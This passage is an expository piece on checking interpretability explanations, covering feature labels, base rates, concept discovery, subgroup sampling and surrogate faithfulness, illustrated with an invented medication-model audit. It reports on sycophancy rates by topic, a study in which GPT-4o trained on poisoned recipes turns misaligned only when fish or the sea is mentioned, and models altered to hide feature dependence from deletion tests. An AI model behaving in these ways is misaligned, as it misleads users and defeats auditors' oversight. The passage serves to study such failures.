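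Even a good label may describe a feature that appears in only one training run. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several autoencoders on the same model, GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. They ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run, while about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features had none. The cause was a single direction that accounts for nearly all the variation in the model's activity, which each autoencoder represents with a different combination of features. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training, the share of top features with a match rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. An auditor who saves time by labelling only the most important features could therefore be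 labelling the least stable ones.

Another approach is to label features without using examples. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to write a label directly from a feature's direction. With the most training, their largest version agreed with existing labels for 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set. But those labels came from Neuronpedia, a public database, and were summaries of top examples. Meng and colleagues found the labels so uneven in quality that they had to filter them first, and they acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove a label correct. A model that learns from such labels may also learn their mistakes.

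### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label is too broad if it describes texts on which the feature doesn't fire, and too narrow if the feature fires on texts that the label doesn't describe.

| | Feature active | Feature silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Label fits the text** | Correct | Label too broad |
| **Label does not fit** | Label too narrow | Correct |

The medical search system has an example of each. One question was about what laboratory monitoring newborns need while taking retinoids, a family of drugs for skin disease. A passage with the answer recommended liver function tests and measurements of blood fats every three months. Any doctor would call these laboratory tests, but the passage never uses the word, and the feature labelled "laboratory" did not activate. The passage ranked 23rd. Another question was about how kidney stones affect quality of life, and the active features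 included one labelled "pandemic impact", although the question doesn't mention a pandemic. The feature may respond to the impact of illness more generally, and its strongest examples may have come from articles about a pandemic.

The same label can have both faults. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a feature whose top examples show a model planning an answer or subtracting 5 from both sides of an equation. "Step-by-step reasoning" would be an obvious label. But the feature also fired strongly on a sentence about a laboratory rack that holds samples sorted by category, which involves no reasoning, and did not fire on a paraphrase of one of its own top examples. It apparently responds to a set of technical words that people often use when solving problems.

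(The paper calls the sentence about the rack a false positive, because it treats the feature as a detector of reasoning. When the label is the thing on trial, as it is here, a false positive is a text that the label fits but on which the feature is silent.)

A reader can't tell that a label is too broad from the top examples, since the feature fired on all of them. Tian and colleagues tested for this by measuring a feature's sensitivity, the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that activate it. For each feature, they collected the ten snippets that activated it most strongly and sampled five from its other activating snippets, favoring stronger activations. They had a language model write ten new texts of the same kind based on these snippets, and counted how many activated the feature. For a feature that fires on mentions of watermelon, the new texts might describe a melon-eating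 contest or a sorbet recipe.

They left the label out of the prompt because, in early trials, adding an automated label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They attributed this to labels that were sometimes too general and imprecise. This is indirect evidence that the standard procedure produces labels that are too broad.

The main test used a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B. Most features were sensitive. But of 1,347 features with a labelling score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. These results are imprecise because each feature was tested on only ten texts. If the texts were independent, a feature with a true sensitivity of 70% would fire on half or fewer about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 are probably more sensitive than measured.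 The same feature would fire on a fifth or fewer only about once in 600 tries, so chance is a poor explanation for the 23.

The language model might also have written bad imitations. To check this, the researchers mixed 62 new texts that had failed to activate their features with real activating texts and unrelated ones. Human judges who didn't know which was which rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the real activating texts. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated. The judges could not see what set the failed texts apart, so it would be difficult to write a label that describes the difference.

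The figure of about 6% of well-scored features may be too low, because the study left out many features that might have done worse. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens and those that needed more context than a short snippet. These filters removed 79% of the features in autoencoders of this size. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

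One known cause is feature absorption. An autoencoder may have a feature for mathematics and a more specific one for algebra. Because training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at a time, the mathematics feature can stay inactive on algebra problems, where the algebra feature activates instead. The label "mathematics" would then fit every top example but wrongly suggest that the feature covers algebra. In the medication model, a "questions about doses" feature could similarly fail to activate on questions about children's doses.

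The usual labelling score can miss all this because the test passages on which the feature doesn't fire are often chosen at random. If a feature fires on only half of all texts about watermelon, the label "watermelon" can still score almost perfectly, because few random passages mention watermelon. Tian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between the labelling score and sensitivity.

### What 90% accuracy means for a rare feature

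Even a label with a good, honestly measured score can mislead a reader about ordinary text, because most features are rare. Suppose the auditor labels a feature "risk of overdose", and the feature is active on 0.1% of passages. She tests the label and finds it correct for 90% of the active passages and 90% of the inactive ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 90% of the passages she flags as active using the label are active.

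Suppose the feature is active on 100 of 100,000 ordinary passages. The label flags 90 of those 100, but it also wrongly flags a tenth of the 99,900 passages where the feature is inactive, or 9,990. The feature is therefore active on only 90 of the 10,080 flagged passages, or about 0.9%.

In general, let p be the share of passages on which the feature is active, h the share of active passages that the label flags, and f the false-positive rate, which is the share of silent passages that it flags. Then

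$$\text{share of flagged passages that are active} = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}$$

When p is small, the share of flagged passages that are active depends mostly on the false-positive rate, f. If the label flagged all 100 active passages instead of 90, that share would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half the flagged passages to be active, f would have to fall from 10% of silent passages to about 0.09%.

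Overall accuracy also hides the problem. The label is right for about 90% of ordinary passages, but always predicting that the feature is inactive would be right for about 99.9%.

How much this matters depends on how the reader uses the label. If the hospital uses the feature as an alarm, the label fits 90% of the passages that set it off, so the manager can fairly assume that a flagged passage is about an overdose. But he will nearly always be wrong if he assumes that the feature is active when a question is about an overdose. He can't tell from the label's wording that it is reliable only for the first use.

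A false-positive rate of 10% is too pessimistic for many labels. "Watermelon" fits far fewer than a tenth of ordinary passages, so it can't wrongly flag that many. Broad labels such as "technical vocabulary" or "expresses concern" could easily flag a tenth of passages wrongly, and these are the kind readers find most useful for describing a model's general behaviour.

### When experts did well

The medical study provides the most encouraging human evidence. Bouchacourt and Brison asked five medical experts to read feature labels and judge, on a four-point scale, whether each feature would be active on a given passage. The experts' average judgement was right on 27 of 30 passages. All three errors were among the 15 passages where the feature was active.

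This shows that some labels let knowledgeable people predict a feature's activity on text they haven't seen, which many explanation methods have not been shown to do. But the 30 features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result applies to the best labels, not typical ones. It also reflects the pooled judgement of five experts, and a single reader would probably do worse. In the active passages, the feature was always among the 20 strongest, so the experts didn't have to recognise weak activity.

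Half the passages were active, as in the auditor's balanced test, so the 90% doesn't carry over to ordinary text. What matters there is the false-positive rate, and 15 silent passages can't say much about it. If the true rate is f, the chance of getting 15 silent passages right in a row is (1 − f) to the power of 15. The highest rate that would still give a perfect result 5% of the time is

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18$$

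The experts' perfect record on silent passages therefore rules out false-positive rates above about 18% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In the autoencoder behind most of the study's results, 64 of 3,072 features are active on each text, so an average feature is active on about 2% of texts. Suppose readers catch 80% of the texts where a feature is active, as the experts did. With a false-positive rate of 18%, the feature would be active on only about 9% of the texts they flag, compared with all of them if the rate were zero.

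### How to check a label

The auditor can catch many of these errors before she gives the manager a list of labels. She should collect top examples from several kinds of text, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. For the medication model, these could include questions from parents, questions from pharmacists and text unrelated to medicine. If the examples suggest "overdose" in one collection and "large numbers" in another, she shouldn't rely on either label alone.

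She should also look at examples with weak activity as well as strong. When Gu and colleagues added images with low activity to the top examples, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 73.0% on the bird photographs, and it improved in all eight combinations of dataset and image model that they tried. Bouchacourt and Brison found that MedGemma gave lower probabilities to texts on which a feature was more weakly active. They reasonably see this as a sign that labels can predict the strength of activity, but it also means that the label fits the weaker cases less well.

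Random silent passages make the test too easy, so she needs near-miss negatives, which are texts that resemble the active ones but on which the feature is, or should be, silent. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an automated labeller that uses them. A language model reads the proposed label and writes some prompts that fit it and others that fall just outside it. If the feature is silent on the prompts that fit, the label is too broad. If it fires on the near misses, the label is too narrow. Let A be the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature and B the share of near misses that don't. The label's score is

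$$S = \frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

This average is lower when A and B are unequal, so a label with A = 0.95 and B = 0.50 scores only 0.66. When a label failed, the system examined the evidence and rewrote the label, and over 100 features the score rose from 82.1% to 91.4%. But all the test prompts start from the label, so the method could miss activity on something unrelated to it. A tester who wrote near misses for "song titles" would probably try album titles and poems, but would have no reason to try Wikipedia sentences that begin with a date. Near misses therefore don't replace the search through several datasets.

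To find out how much of a score comes from the procedure itself, a researcher can run the same steps on random directions or on an autoencoder left partly at its random starting values. If her features score 0.90 and the control scores 0.87, she should report both numbers. Beating the control still wouldn't show that the model uses the feature when it answers, which takes a different kind of test.

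Finally, she should measure the false-positive rate on ordinary text. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 silent passages with no errors. That is too many for a panel of doctors to judge, but a language model could judge them and the doctors could spot-check its work. She can then give the manager natural frequencies (counts out of a stated total) instead of a percentage. For her overdose feature, the entry would read: "Out of 100,000 ordinary passages, this label fits 10,080. The feature is active on 90 of those, and on 10 passages that the label does not fit."

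## Finding the cases a concept hides

A well-tested label describes only the cases the auditor saw when she tested it. She may have missed others because the method that built the concept discarded them, because a summary score hid them, or because they all belong to a subgroup that the concept doesn't name.

### Exceptions that the method throws away

Ghorbani and colleagues call their clustering method ACE, for Automatic Concept-based Explanations. They start with 50 images of one class, such as police vans, and cut up each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, for a total of about 7,250. They pad each segment with grey to the size of a full image and run it through the network. Then they sort the segments into 25 clusters by the activity each one produces at a late layer.

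The method then keeps only the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster, which leaves at most 1,000 of the 7,250. Next, it drops whole clusters, keeping only those with segments from more than half of the 50 images, those with more than 50 segments from more than a quarter of the images, and those with more than 100 segments. (These sizes must refer to the clusters before trimming, since no trimmed cluster has more than 40 segments.) Something visible in only 5 of the 50 van images would therefore need an average of more than 20 segments per image for its cluster to be kept. Only the remaining clusters get a TCAV score.

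At least 86% of the segments are gone by then. This figure overstates the loss, because each part of a picture appears at three sizes and many discarded segments are near-copies of ones that stay. But the trimming removes the segments farthest from the centre, where an exception is most likely to be.

Ghorbani and colleagues justify this by saying that a segment unlike the rest of its cluster is either meaningless or belongs to a concept too rare in the class to form its own cluster. The rule is sensible for finding out what the network usually picks up in police vans, but wrong for finding out when it does something unexpected.

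Removing the segments that don't fit also makes the concepts look more coherent. Thirty people tried to find the odd one out among six image segments, and they succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts that humans had labelled. ACE's concepts are clearly coherent, but partly because ACE had already removed the odd segments. Similarly, if the auditor removes every incautious answer from a pile, people will agree that the remaining answers are cautious.

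Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, object that ACE removes outliers without considering how much information is lost. Their method, HU-MCD, also groups image segments, but it tracks what the groups leave out. A segmentation model trained on human annotations cuts 400 images per class into pieces that tend to match whole objects or their parts. The network being explained then processes each piece with the rest of the image masked at nearly every layer. This avoids grey padding, because filler colours can change the output. A clustering algorithm groups the pieces, and for each group the researchers find a few directions in the network's internal activity that capture what the pieces share. Another set of directions, perpendicular to all the concepts, captures everything the concepts miss.

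Let φ be the network's internal activity at its last hidden layer, φ_c the part of it that lies along concept c, and φ_rest the part that lies along none of them. The network's score for a class is a weighted sum of this activity, with weights w, so (leaving out a constant) the score splits in the same way:

$$w \cdot \varphi = \sum_{c} w \cdot \varphi_c + w \cdot \varphi_{\text{rest}}$$

The last term is what the concepts leave unexplained. The same split of the weights gives a completeness figure for the whole class. In one example from the paper, the most important concepts have values of 0.17, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.05, and the full set has a completeness of 0.66. About a third of what matters for that class lies outside the concepts, and a reader of ACE's output would have no way of knowing this.

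People also found these concepts easier to tell apart. Grobrügge and colleagues showed 41 participants pictures with one region highlighted and asked them to match the region to one of five concepts, each represented by ten example segments. Participants chose correctly 70.2% of the time with HU-MCD, 42.9% with ACE and 31.2% with MCD, the earlier method that HU-MCD extends. Random choice would give 20%, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below that.

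The differences are large, but no participant had to judge what a concept left out. In a separate test, the researchers masked concepts in order of importance and checked how fast the network's accuracy fell. HU-MCD did well there too. But to get meaningful averages, they excluded segments that best matched the unexplained part and masked only concepts present in at least 75% of the images. The test therefore left out rare things, much as ACE does.

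Completeness has a similar weakness. A concept that matters in one image out of a hundred hardly changes the score, and a score of 0.66 indicates that something is missing but not what it is. An auditor could learn more from the method by calculating the unexplained term for each image and looking at the images where it is largest.

### Exceptions that a score absorbs

A score can lose exceptions even when every case is still in the data. In the TCAV score of Kim and colleagues, this happens at the last step. Each zebra image x has its own sensitivity S(x), the rate at which the zebra output changes as the image's internal activity moves in the "striped" direction v. This number has a sign and a size, but the score is only a count of the positive signs, as a share of all the images. Suppose that S is +0.01 for 90 of 100 zebra images and −5 for the other 10. The score is 90/100 = 0.9, but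 the mean is

$$\frac{90 \times 0.01 + 10 \times (-5)}{100} = -0.491$$

A reader who sees a score of 0.9 would expect that pushing the images towards stripes makes the network more confident that they show zebras. The push does raise the output for 90 images, but by almost nothing. It lowers the output for the other 10 by 500 times as much, so the average output falls. The score would still be 0.9 if the sensitivities were +5 for the 90 images and −0.01 for the 10.

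Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one could use the sizes of the sensitivities instead, but the mean also has faults. A mean of −0.491 doesn't show that nine images in ten move slightly the other way. A single extreme image can determine the mean, whereas one image out of 100 can change the count-based score by at most 0.01. The auditor loses the least information by reporting both numbers and the most extreme sensitivities, and by looking at the images behind them.

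The score does serve the purpose Kim and colleagues designed it for, which was to describe a whole class with a single number so that nobody had to go through explanations image by image. In one test, they trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in them, which were wrong more often for some networks than for others. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate how much each one relied on the picture and how much on the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched these estimates. When 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

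The score also helped reveal a mistake in a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Aneurysms had a relatively high score for the mild grade, although doctors associate them with a more severe grade. The network did often grade mild cases as moderate. But this mistake was common enough to affect the score for the whole class. If it had affected one mild case in a hundred, the score would have changed by at most 0.01.

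Kim and colleagues check their scores with a statistical test, and a reader could easily take a passed test to mean that exceptions are rare. Its purpose is to weed out meaningless directions, which is why they learn v about 500 times, against different random photographs. If the average score over these runs is T and the standard deviation is s, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{T - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{500}}$$

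A large value means the score differs reliably from 0.5, which makes the test a useful filter. In one layer of a network, for example, it removed the concept "dotted", which had a high score for zebras.

But the repeated runs change the direction v and use the same zebra images each time. The same ten images could have a sensitivity of −5 in every run, and the score would then be a stable 0.9 and pass the test easily. Passing the test also doesn't mean that a concept matters much. With s = 0.1, an average score of 0.52 gives t ≈ 4.5, which is highly significant but of little practical interest.

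The test can even hide a subgroup. If a concept strongly raises the output for half of a class and strongly lowers it for the other half, the score is about 0.5, and the test gives no reason to keep the concept, although it matters for every image.

*FastCAV* (2025), which proposes a faster way to compute the concept direction, compared its TCAV scores with those from the standard calculation. The averages were similar, but the standard deviations over repeated runs clearly differed. An average score alone therefore hides how much the result varies between runs, as well as which images depart from it.

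### Exceptions that gather in one subgroup

The medication model shows the third kind of loss. The numbers here are invented. Of the 10,000 answers, 100 are incautious, and all 100 are among the 200 answers about children's doses. "The model is cautious about medication" is therefore true of 99% of all answers but only 50% of those about children's doses, so a parent asking about a dose can't rely on it.

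An overall rate r is a weighted average of the rates in the groups. If w_g is a group's share of all the answers and r_g the rate within it, then

$$r = \sum_{g} w_g\, r_g = 0.98 \times 0 + 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$$

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that the largest groups dominate such an average. Even if every answer about children were incautious, the overall rate would be only 2%.

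Reading a few answers at random doesn't help much either. When a share p of the answers are exceptions, the chance that n random answers include none is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Answers the auditor reads | Incautious answers she can expect | Chance that she sees none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 at random | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 at random | 1 | 37% |
| 300 at random | 3 | 5% |
| 10 about children's doses | 5 | 0.1% |

She needs to read about 300 random answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one incautious answer. Only about six of the 300 would concern children, so she could easily dismiss the two or three bad ones as chance. If she read ten answers about children instead, she would almost certainly see the problem.

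*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the name for this problem, hidden stratification, to work on medical imaging by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. A model that reads scans can have excellent overall accuracy while consistently missing a rare, aggressive type of cancer.

Trait words for language models can also hide the cases where they fit badly. Willison (2026) quotes an analysis by Anthropic of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in only 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Describing Claude as "rarely sycophantic" in these conversations would be fair overall, but could mislead somebody asking about their faith.

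Anthropic could see the difference because it had sorted the conversations by subject. The word "sycophantic" also covers several behaviours, since the classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. Readers can't tell from the 38% rate which of these went wrong when people asked about spirituality.

### Sampling by group

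The auditor can find exceptions in subgroups by stratified sampling, in which she divides the answers into groups and reads some from each. If she makes 20 groups by type of patient (children, pregnant women, people with kidney disease and so on) and reads ten answers from each, she reads 200 answers instead of the 300 random ones. She is almost certain to notice a problem with the answers about children.

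She can't pool the 200 answers to get an overall rate, because answers about children are a twentieth of the sample but only a fiftieth of all answers. Five of the 200 would probably be incautious, which would give a rate of 2.5% instead of the true 1%. To correct for this, she has to weight each group's rate by the group's real size, as in the formula above.

Ten answers are enough to detect a 50% rate of incautious answers, but too few to measure it precisely. If five of the ten are incautious, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. If none are, it could still be as high as 26%. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* warns that even 30 people in a subgroup can't support a strong claim in either direction. The same is true of 30 answers. If 15 are incautious, the plausible range is still about 31% to 69%.

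Small samples also create false alarms. Suppose a model is sycophantic in 9% of conversations on every subject. If the auditor reads ten conversations on each of 20 subjects, about one subject will probably show a rate of 30% or more by chance. This affects reports that single out the weakest results. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), a test of 13 language models, recommends giving results for each kind of risk beside the overall mean. One model averaged 0.61 overall and −0.85 on its two weakest kinds of risk. This is a good recommendation, but the two lowest of many scores are probably low partly by chance, so the auditor should use answers she hasn't read to check any group that looks bad.

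A more serious limit is that she has to think of the right groups. Suppose 2,000 of the answers concern children, and all 100 incautious ones are among the 200 about liquid medicines. The rate for children is now 5%, and if she reads ten of their answers, she will miss the problem 60% of the time. If she also divides the 20 types of patient by ten types of medicine, she has 200 groups and, at ten answers each, 2,000 answers to read.

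Some groups would not occur to anybody. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, created models with this kind of hidden behaviour. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. When they asked it general questions unrelated to cooking, 100 times each, it gave no misaligned (harmful or ill-intentioned) answers. When they changed the questions to mention fish or the sea, it gave some. It responded this way 8.7% of the time to a remark about boredom on a fishing trip, but never to the same remark about a road trip.

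An auditor who sampled only the general questions would find nothing, however many answers she read. Even if she thought to try the remark about fishing, a sample of ten answers would contain no misaligned ones about 40% of the time. The researchers knew where to look because they had put the behaviour there. Their set-up, which they describe as small and artificial, still shows that a clean result holds only for the kinds of question tested.

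### Reading the worst-explained cases first

The auditor doesn't have to guess the groups if she can measure where her explanation fails. If the model is "cautious about medication", every answer should contain a warning, so she can check for warnings and read the answers that have none. In the invented example, these are the 100 incautious answers, and she would soon notice that they all concern children. By contrast, someone who labels a feature from its top-activating examples sees only the cases that fit best.

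Reading the worst cases first works well when failures are concentrated. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on clinical questions. On average, 12.0% of the answers to a question contained a high-risk error, but for several questions the rate was above 60% even when averaged over six ways of running the models. Every model got the same question wrong. Someone reading the worst cases first would find these questions right away, while someone reading at random might take a long time to reach them.

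The auditor needs a verdict on all 10,000 answers, and she would probably use another language model to judge them. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 cautious answers, it adds 99 false alarms to the 100 real exceptions. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, used GPT-4o to judge answers and then examined a stratified sample of 400. GPT-4o had marked some harmless answers as unsafe, usually because it had misread the context or reacted to strongly cautionary wording.

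False alarms waste the auditor's time, but missed exceptions are worse. An answer might give a parent the adult dose and end with "ask your pharmacist if you have any questions". If the judge counts that as a warning, the answer agrees with the explanation and isn't sent to her for review. She can estimate how often this happens only by also reading some of the answers the judge passed.

### Showing criticisms beside typical examples

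A third approach starts from the examples readers see. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) argues that typical examples, or prototypes, rarely give people a good picture of complex data. The paper adds "criticisms", which are examples that the prototypes don't represent well.

To choose them, they compare the prototypes with the full data. Let x_1 to x_n be all the cases and z_1 to z_m the prototypes, and let k measure how similar two cases are, from 0 to 1. For any case x, they compute

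$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x, z_j)$$

The first term is the average similarity of x to all the data, and the second is its average similarity to the prototypes. Cases like x are underrepresented among the prototypes if f(x) is far above zero and overrepresented if it is far below. Statisticians call f the witness function, and Lloyd and Ghahramani had used it in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* to show where a statistical model differs most from its data. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo choose as criticisms the cases where f is farthest from zero, with an extra term that favours variety among them.

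Suppose the 9,800 answers about adults fall into ten types of 980 each, and the auditor has one prototype for each type but none for the 200 answers about children. For simplicity, let the similarity be 1 within a type and 0 between types. For an answer about an adult, f = 0.098 − 0.1 = −0.002. For an answer about a child, f = 0.02 − 0 = 0.02, which is ten times as far from zero, so an answer about a child becomes the first criticism.

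If we added one strange answer that resembled no other, its f would be about 1/10,000 (0.0001). That is closer to zero than the f of a typical answer about an adult, so the strange answer would be one of the last cases chosen. Criticisms are therefore good at revealing neglected groups but poor at revealing isolated oddities, although the name might suggest the opposite.

They also depend on how the auditor measures similarity. The formula doesn't take into account whether the model was cautious. If she compares answers by the subject of the question, children's doses come up because the prototypes underrepresent them, and there is an even chance that the answer she sees contains a warning. If she compares the wording of whole answers, an incautious answer worded like the others won't stand out.

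The evidence that criticisms help people is slight. In slides on the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) describes its pilot study, in which four people looked at pictures of animals and assigned a new picture to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with randomly chosen images and 56% with all the images. They took 1.37 minutes per question with prototypes and criticisms, compared with 1.04 with prototypes alone.

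Each person answered 18 scored questions, divided among the four conditions, so the advantage of criticisms over prototypes alone is about two answers. Jitkrittum lists the small number of participants among the open questions about the paper. The task also tested whether people understood groups of pictures, which is easier than predicting what a model will do. It did not test whether readers of an explanation use the exceptions they see.

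### Describing the exceptions once they turn up

Once the auditor has found 100 exceptions, she has to summarise them too. Clustering may not help, because outliers often have little in common. *Interpretable Outlier Summarization* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes them with short rules instead. Its algorithm starts with cases that an outlier detector has already marked as normal or unusual, and repeatedly splits the data to separate the two. It also penalises the total number of conditions in the rules, so that a person can read them. In the paper's tests on standard datasets, it needed fewer and simpler rules than other decision-tree methods.

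For the medication model, a rule might be "concerns a child and asks about a liquid medicine". The manager could then send all such questions to a pharmacist. But the algorithm can use only the properties that someone has recorded. If nobody noted whose dose each question was about, it might return a rule such as "the answer is shorter than 40 words", which could fit the exceptions well without helping a parent know when to be careful.

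## Checking whether the explanation matches the model

Suppose the auditor reports that the medication model attaches warnings because it recognises dangerous drugs. The manager understands her correctly and expects a warning on every answer about blood thinners. If the model really responds to alarming words, her explanation will lead him to make wrong predictions about calmly worded questions. A test of readers could easily count these as his mistakes, so she should check the explanation against the model before she tests whether anyone understands it.

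### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

The surrogate that Kumar and Ahuja use to predict the output from the explanation is a weighted sum, and they measure unfaithfulness by the average gap between its result and the model's real output. Let p_{i,k} be the strength of concept k in an input and α_{i,k} its importance for output i. Leaving out a constant, the rebuilt score is

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k} \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}$$

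Suppose the medication model scores two options, "warning" and "no warning". In one question, "names two drugs" has a strength of 0.8 and "asks about a dose" has a strength of 0.5. These concepts have importances of 2 and 1 for "warning", and 0.5 and 2.4 for "no warning".

| Option | Rebuilt score | Model's score | Rebuilt probability | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.1 | 3.0 | 62% | 88% |
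| No warning | 0.5 × 0.8 + 2.4 × 0.5 = 1.6 | 1.0 | 38% | 12% |

The scores are off by 0.9 and 0.6, an average of 0.75. For the probabilities, Kumar and Ahuja add up the differences and halve the total, which gives 0.26 here (0 means identical and 1 means no overlap). They report both numbers because each has a weakness. The scale of the scores varies from model to model, and the probability gap depends mostly on the top option. The explanation in the example picks the right option, so it would get a perfect score on a measure that checked only the top choice, even though it makes a near-certain warning look only moderately likely.

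### Why deleting concepts is an unreliable test

Many papers on concept discovery delete concepts in order of importance and measure how the model's accuracy falls, as Grobrügge and colleagues did, on the theory that a faithful explanation ranks the concepts that matter most first. Ghorbani and colleagues delete a concept by painting its pixels grey. Another method, CRAFT, sets the concept's value to zero in the network's internal activity.

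Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Painting a van's wheels grey leaves two round shapes, so part of the concept may remain, and the paint may also cover some of the bodywork. The edited picture is also unlike anything in the training data, and a network can behave unpredictably on such inputs. A fall in accuracy could therefore be caused by the strange picture rather than the missing wheels. They cite work in which researchers hid a model's dependence on undesirable features by changing how it behaved on unrealistic inputs. The model still used those features on ordinary inputs.

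The objection also applies to Canizales and colleagues' method of deleting concepts from a model's internal activity. But deletion is at least an attempt to find out what happens when a concept changes, and a surrogate is not, so the objection is a reason to interpret deletion tests cautiously rather than to give them up.

### Complex surrogates and the random-concept check

A surrogate can also make an explanation look better than it is. Two earlier discovery methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP, each came with a surrogate. ICE's surrogate reconstructs the network's internal activity from the concepts, then runs the network's own last layer on the result. ConceptSHAP trains an additional small neural network, with about a million adjustable numbers, to do the reconstruction. In the comparison below, getting from the concepts to an output takes about 614,000 arithmetic operations with ICE's surrogate,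 about 205 million with ConceptSHAP's, and 200 with the weighted sum.

This complexity matters to Kumar and Ahuja because the surrogate stands for the reader's own reasoning. If it takes a trained neural network to get from the explanation to the output, a good score shows that the concepts contain enough information to recover the output, but not that a person could do it. The two older surrogates also don't use the importances, so an explanation could list them in the wrong order without lowering its score.

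No one has a set of explanations whose faithfulness is known, so Kumar and Ahuja made three for a network that sorts photographs into 101 categories. The first is perfect because it uses the weights of the network's last layer as its concepts and importances. The second keeps those concepts but draws the importances at random, and the third draws both at random. A sound measure should give the first a perfect score, the second a worse one and the third the worst. The table gives the probability gap and, in brackets, how often the rebuilt output and the network's output have the same top category.

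| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 (100%) | 0.862 (97.5%) | 0.883 (1.3%) |
| ICE | 0.000 (100%) | 0.000 (100%) | 0.882 (3.3%) |
| ConceptSHAP, trained to match probabilities | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.125 (97.6%) |
| ConceptSHAP, trained to match scores | 0.883 (6.1%) | 0.883 (6.1%) | 0.883 (6.1%) |

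Only the weighted sum passes. ICE's surrogate can't detect the random importances, and one version of ConceptSHAP's surrogate scores meaningless concepts far above perfect ones. Some of ConceptSHAP's poor result may come from how Kumar and Ahuja trained it, since their appendix gives a starting learning rate of 0.1, which is high for the optimiser they used. Even so, a measure is a poor way to judge an explanation if its result depends on whether a training run went well.

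In the first row, an explanation with random importances still picked the right category 97.5% of the time, so agreement on the top category is not evidence that the importances are correct.

### How existing methods score

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods for discovering concepts, with five concepts per category. The methods were ICE, ConceptSHAP, CRAFT, a sparse autoencoder, CDISCO (which uses a standard matrix decomposition), MCD, and its successor HU-MCD, by Grobrügge and colleagues. The rank correlation measures how closely the explanation's ranking of all the categories matches the network's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

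| Method | Probability gap | Same top category | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. On two other image networks the sparse autoencoder again had the smallest gap, but it was 0.226 on one and 0.567 on the other. On a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's rebuilt estimates were off by 3.67 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6. (The network itself is wrong about people's ages by 5.14 years on average.)

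Whether "not faithful" is too harsh depends on what the reader wants to know. Part of the probability gap may be due to scale. Halving every importance in the medication example would lower the rebuilt probability of a warning from 62% to 56% without changing the order of the options, and a reader who only compares concepts with one another wouldn't notice. Scale doesn't affect the rank correlation, but with 101 categories that measure mostly reflects the order of categories to which the network assigns very low probabilities. Five of the seven methods are good enough for rebuilding the network's top choice, but none is reliable for finding how much probability the network gave that choice or what its second choice was.

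Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons for the poor results. Most of the methods find a category's concepts using only pictures of that category, so the concepts for "van" may not explain why a picture of a dog gets a low van score. Some, including HU-MCD, also rely on an unexplained term, which the test sets to zero because a reader never sees it. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily with more concepts, and both levelled off. HU-MCD beat MCD only when there were few concepts, although it had looked better in its own paper's deletion test.

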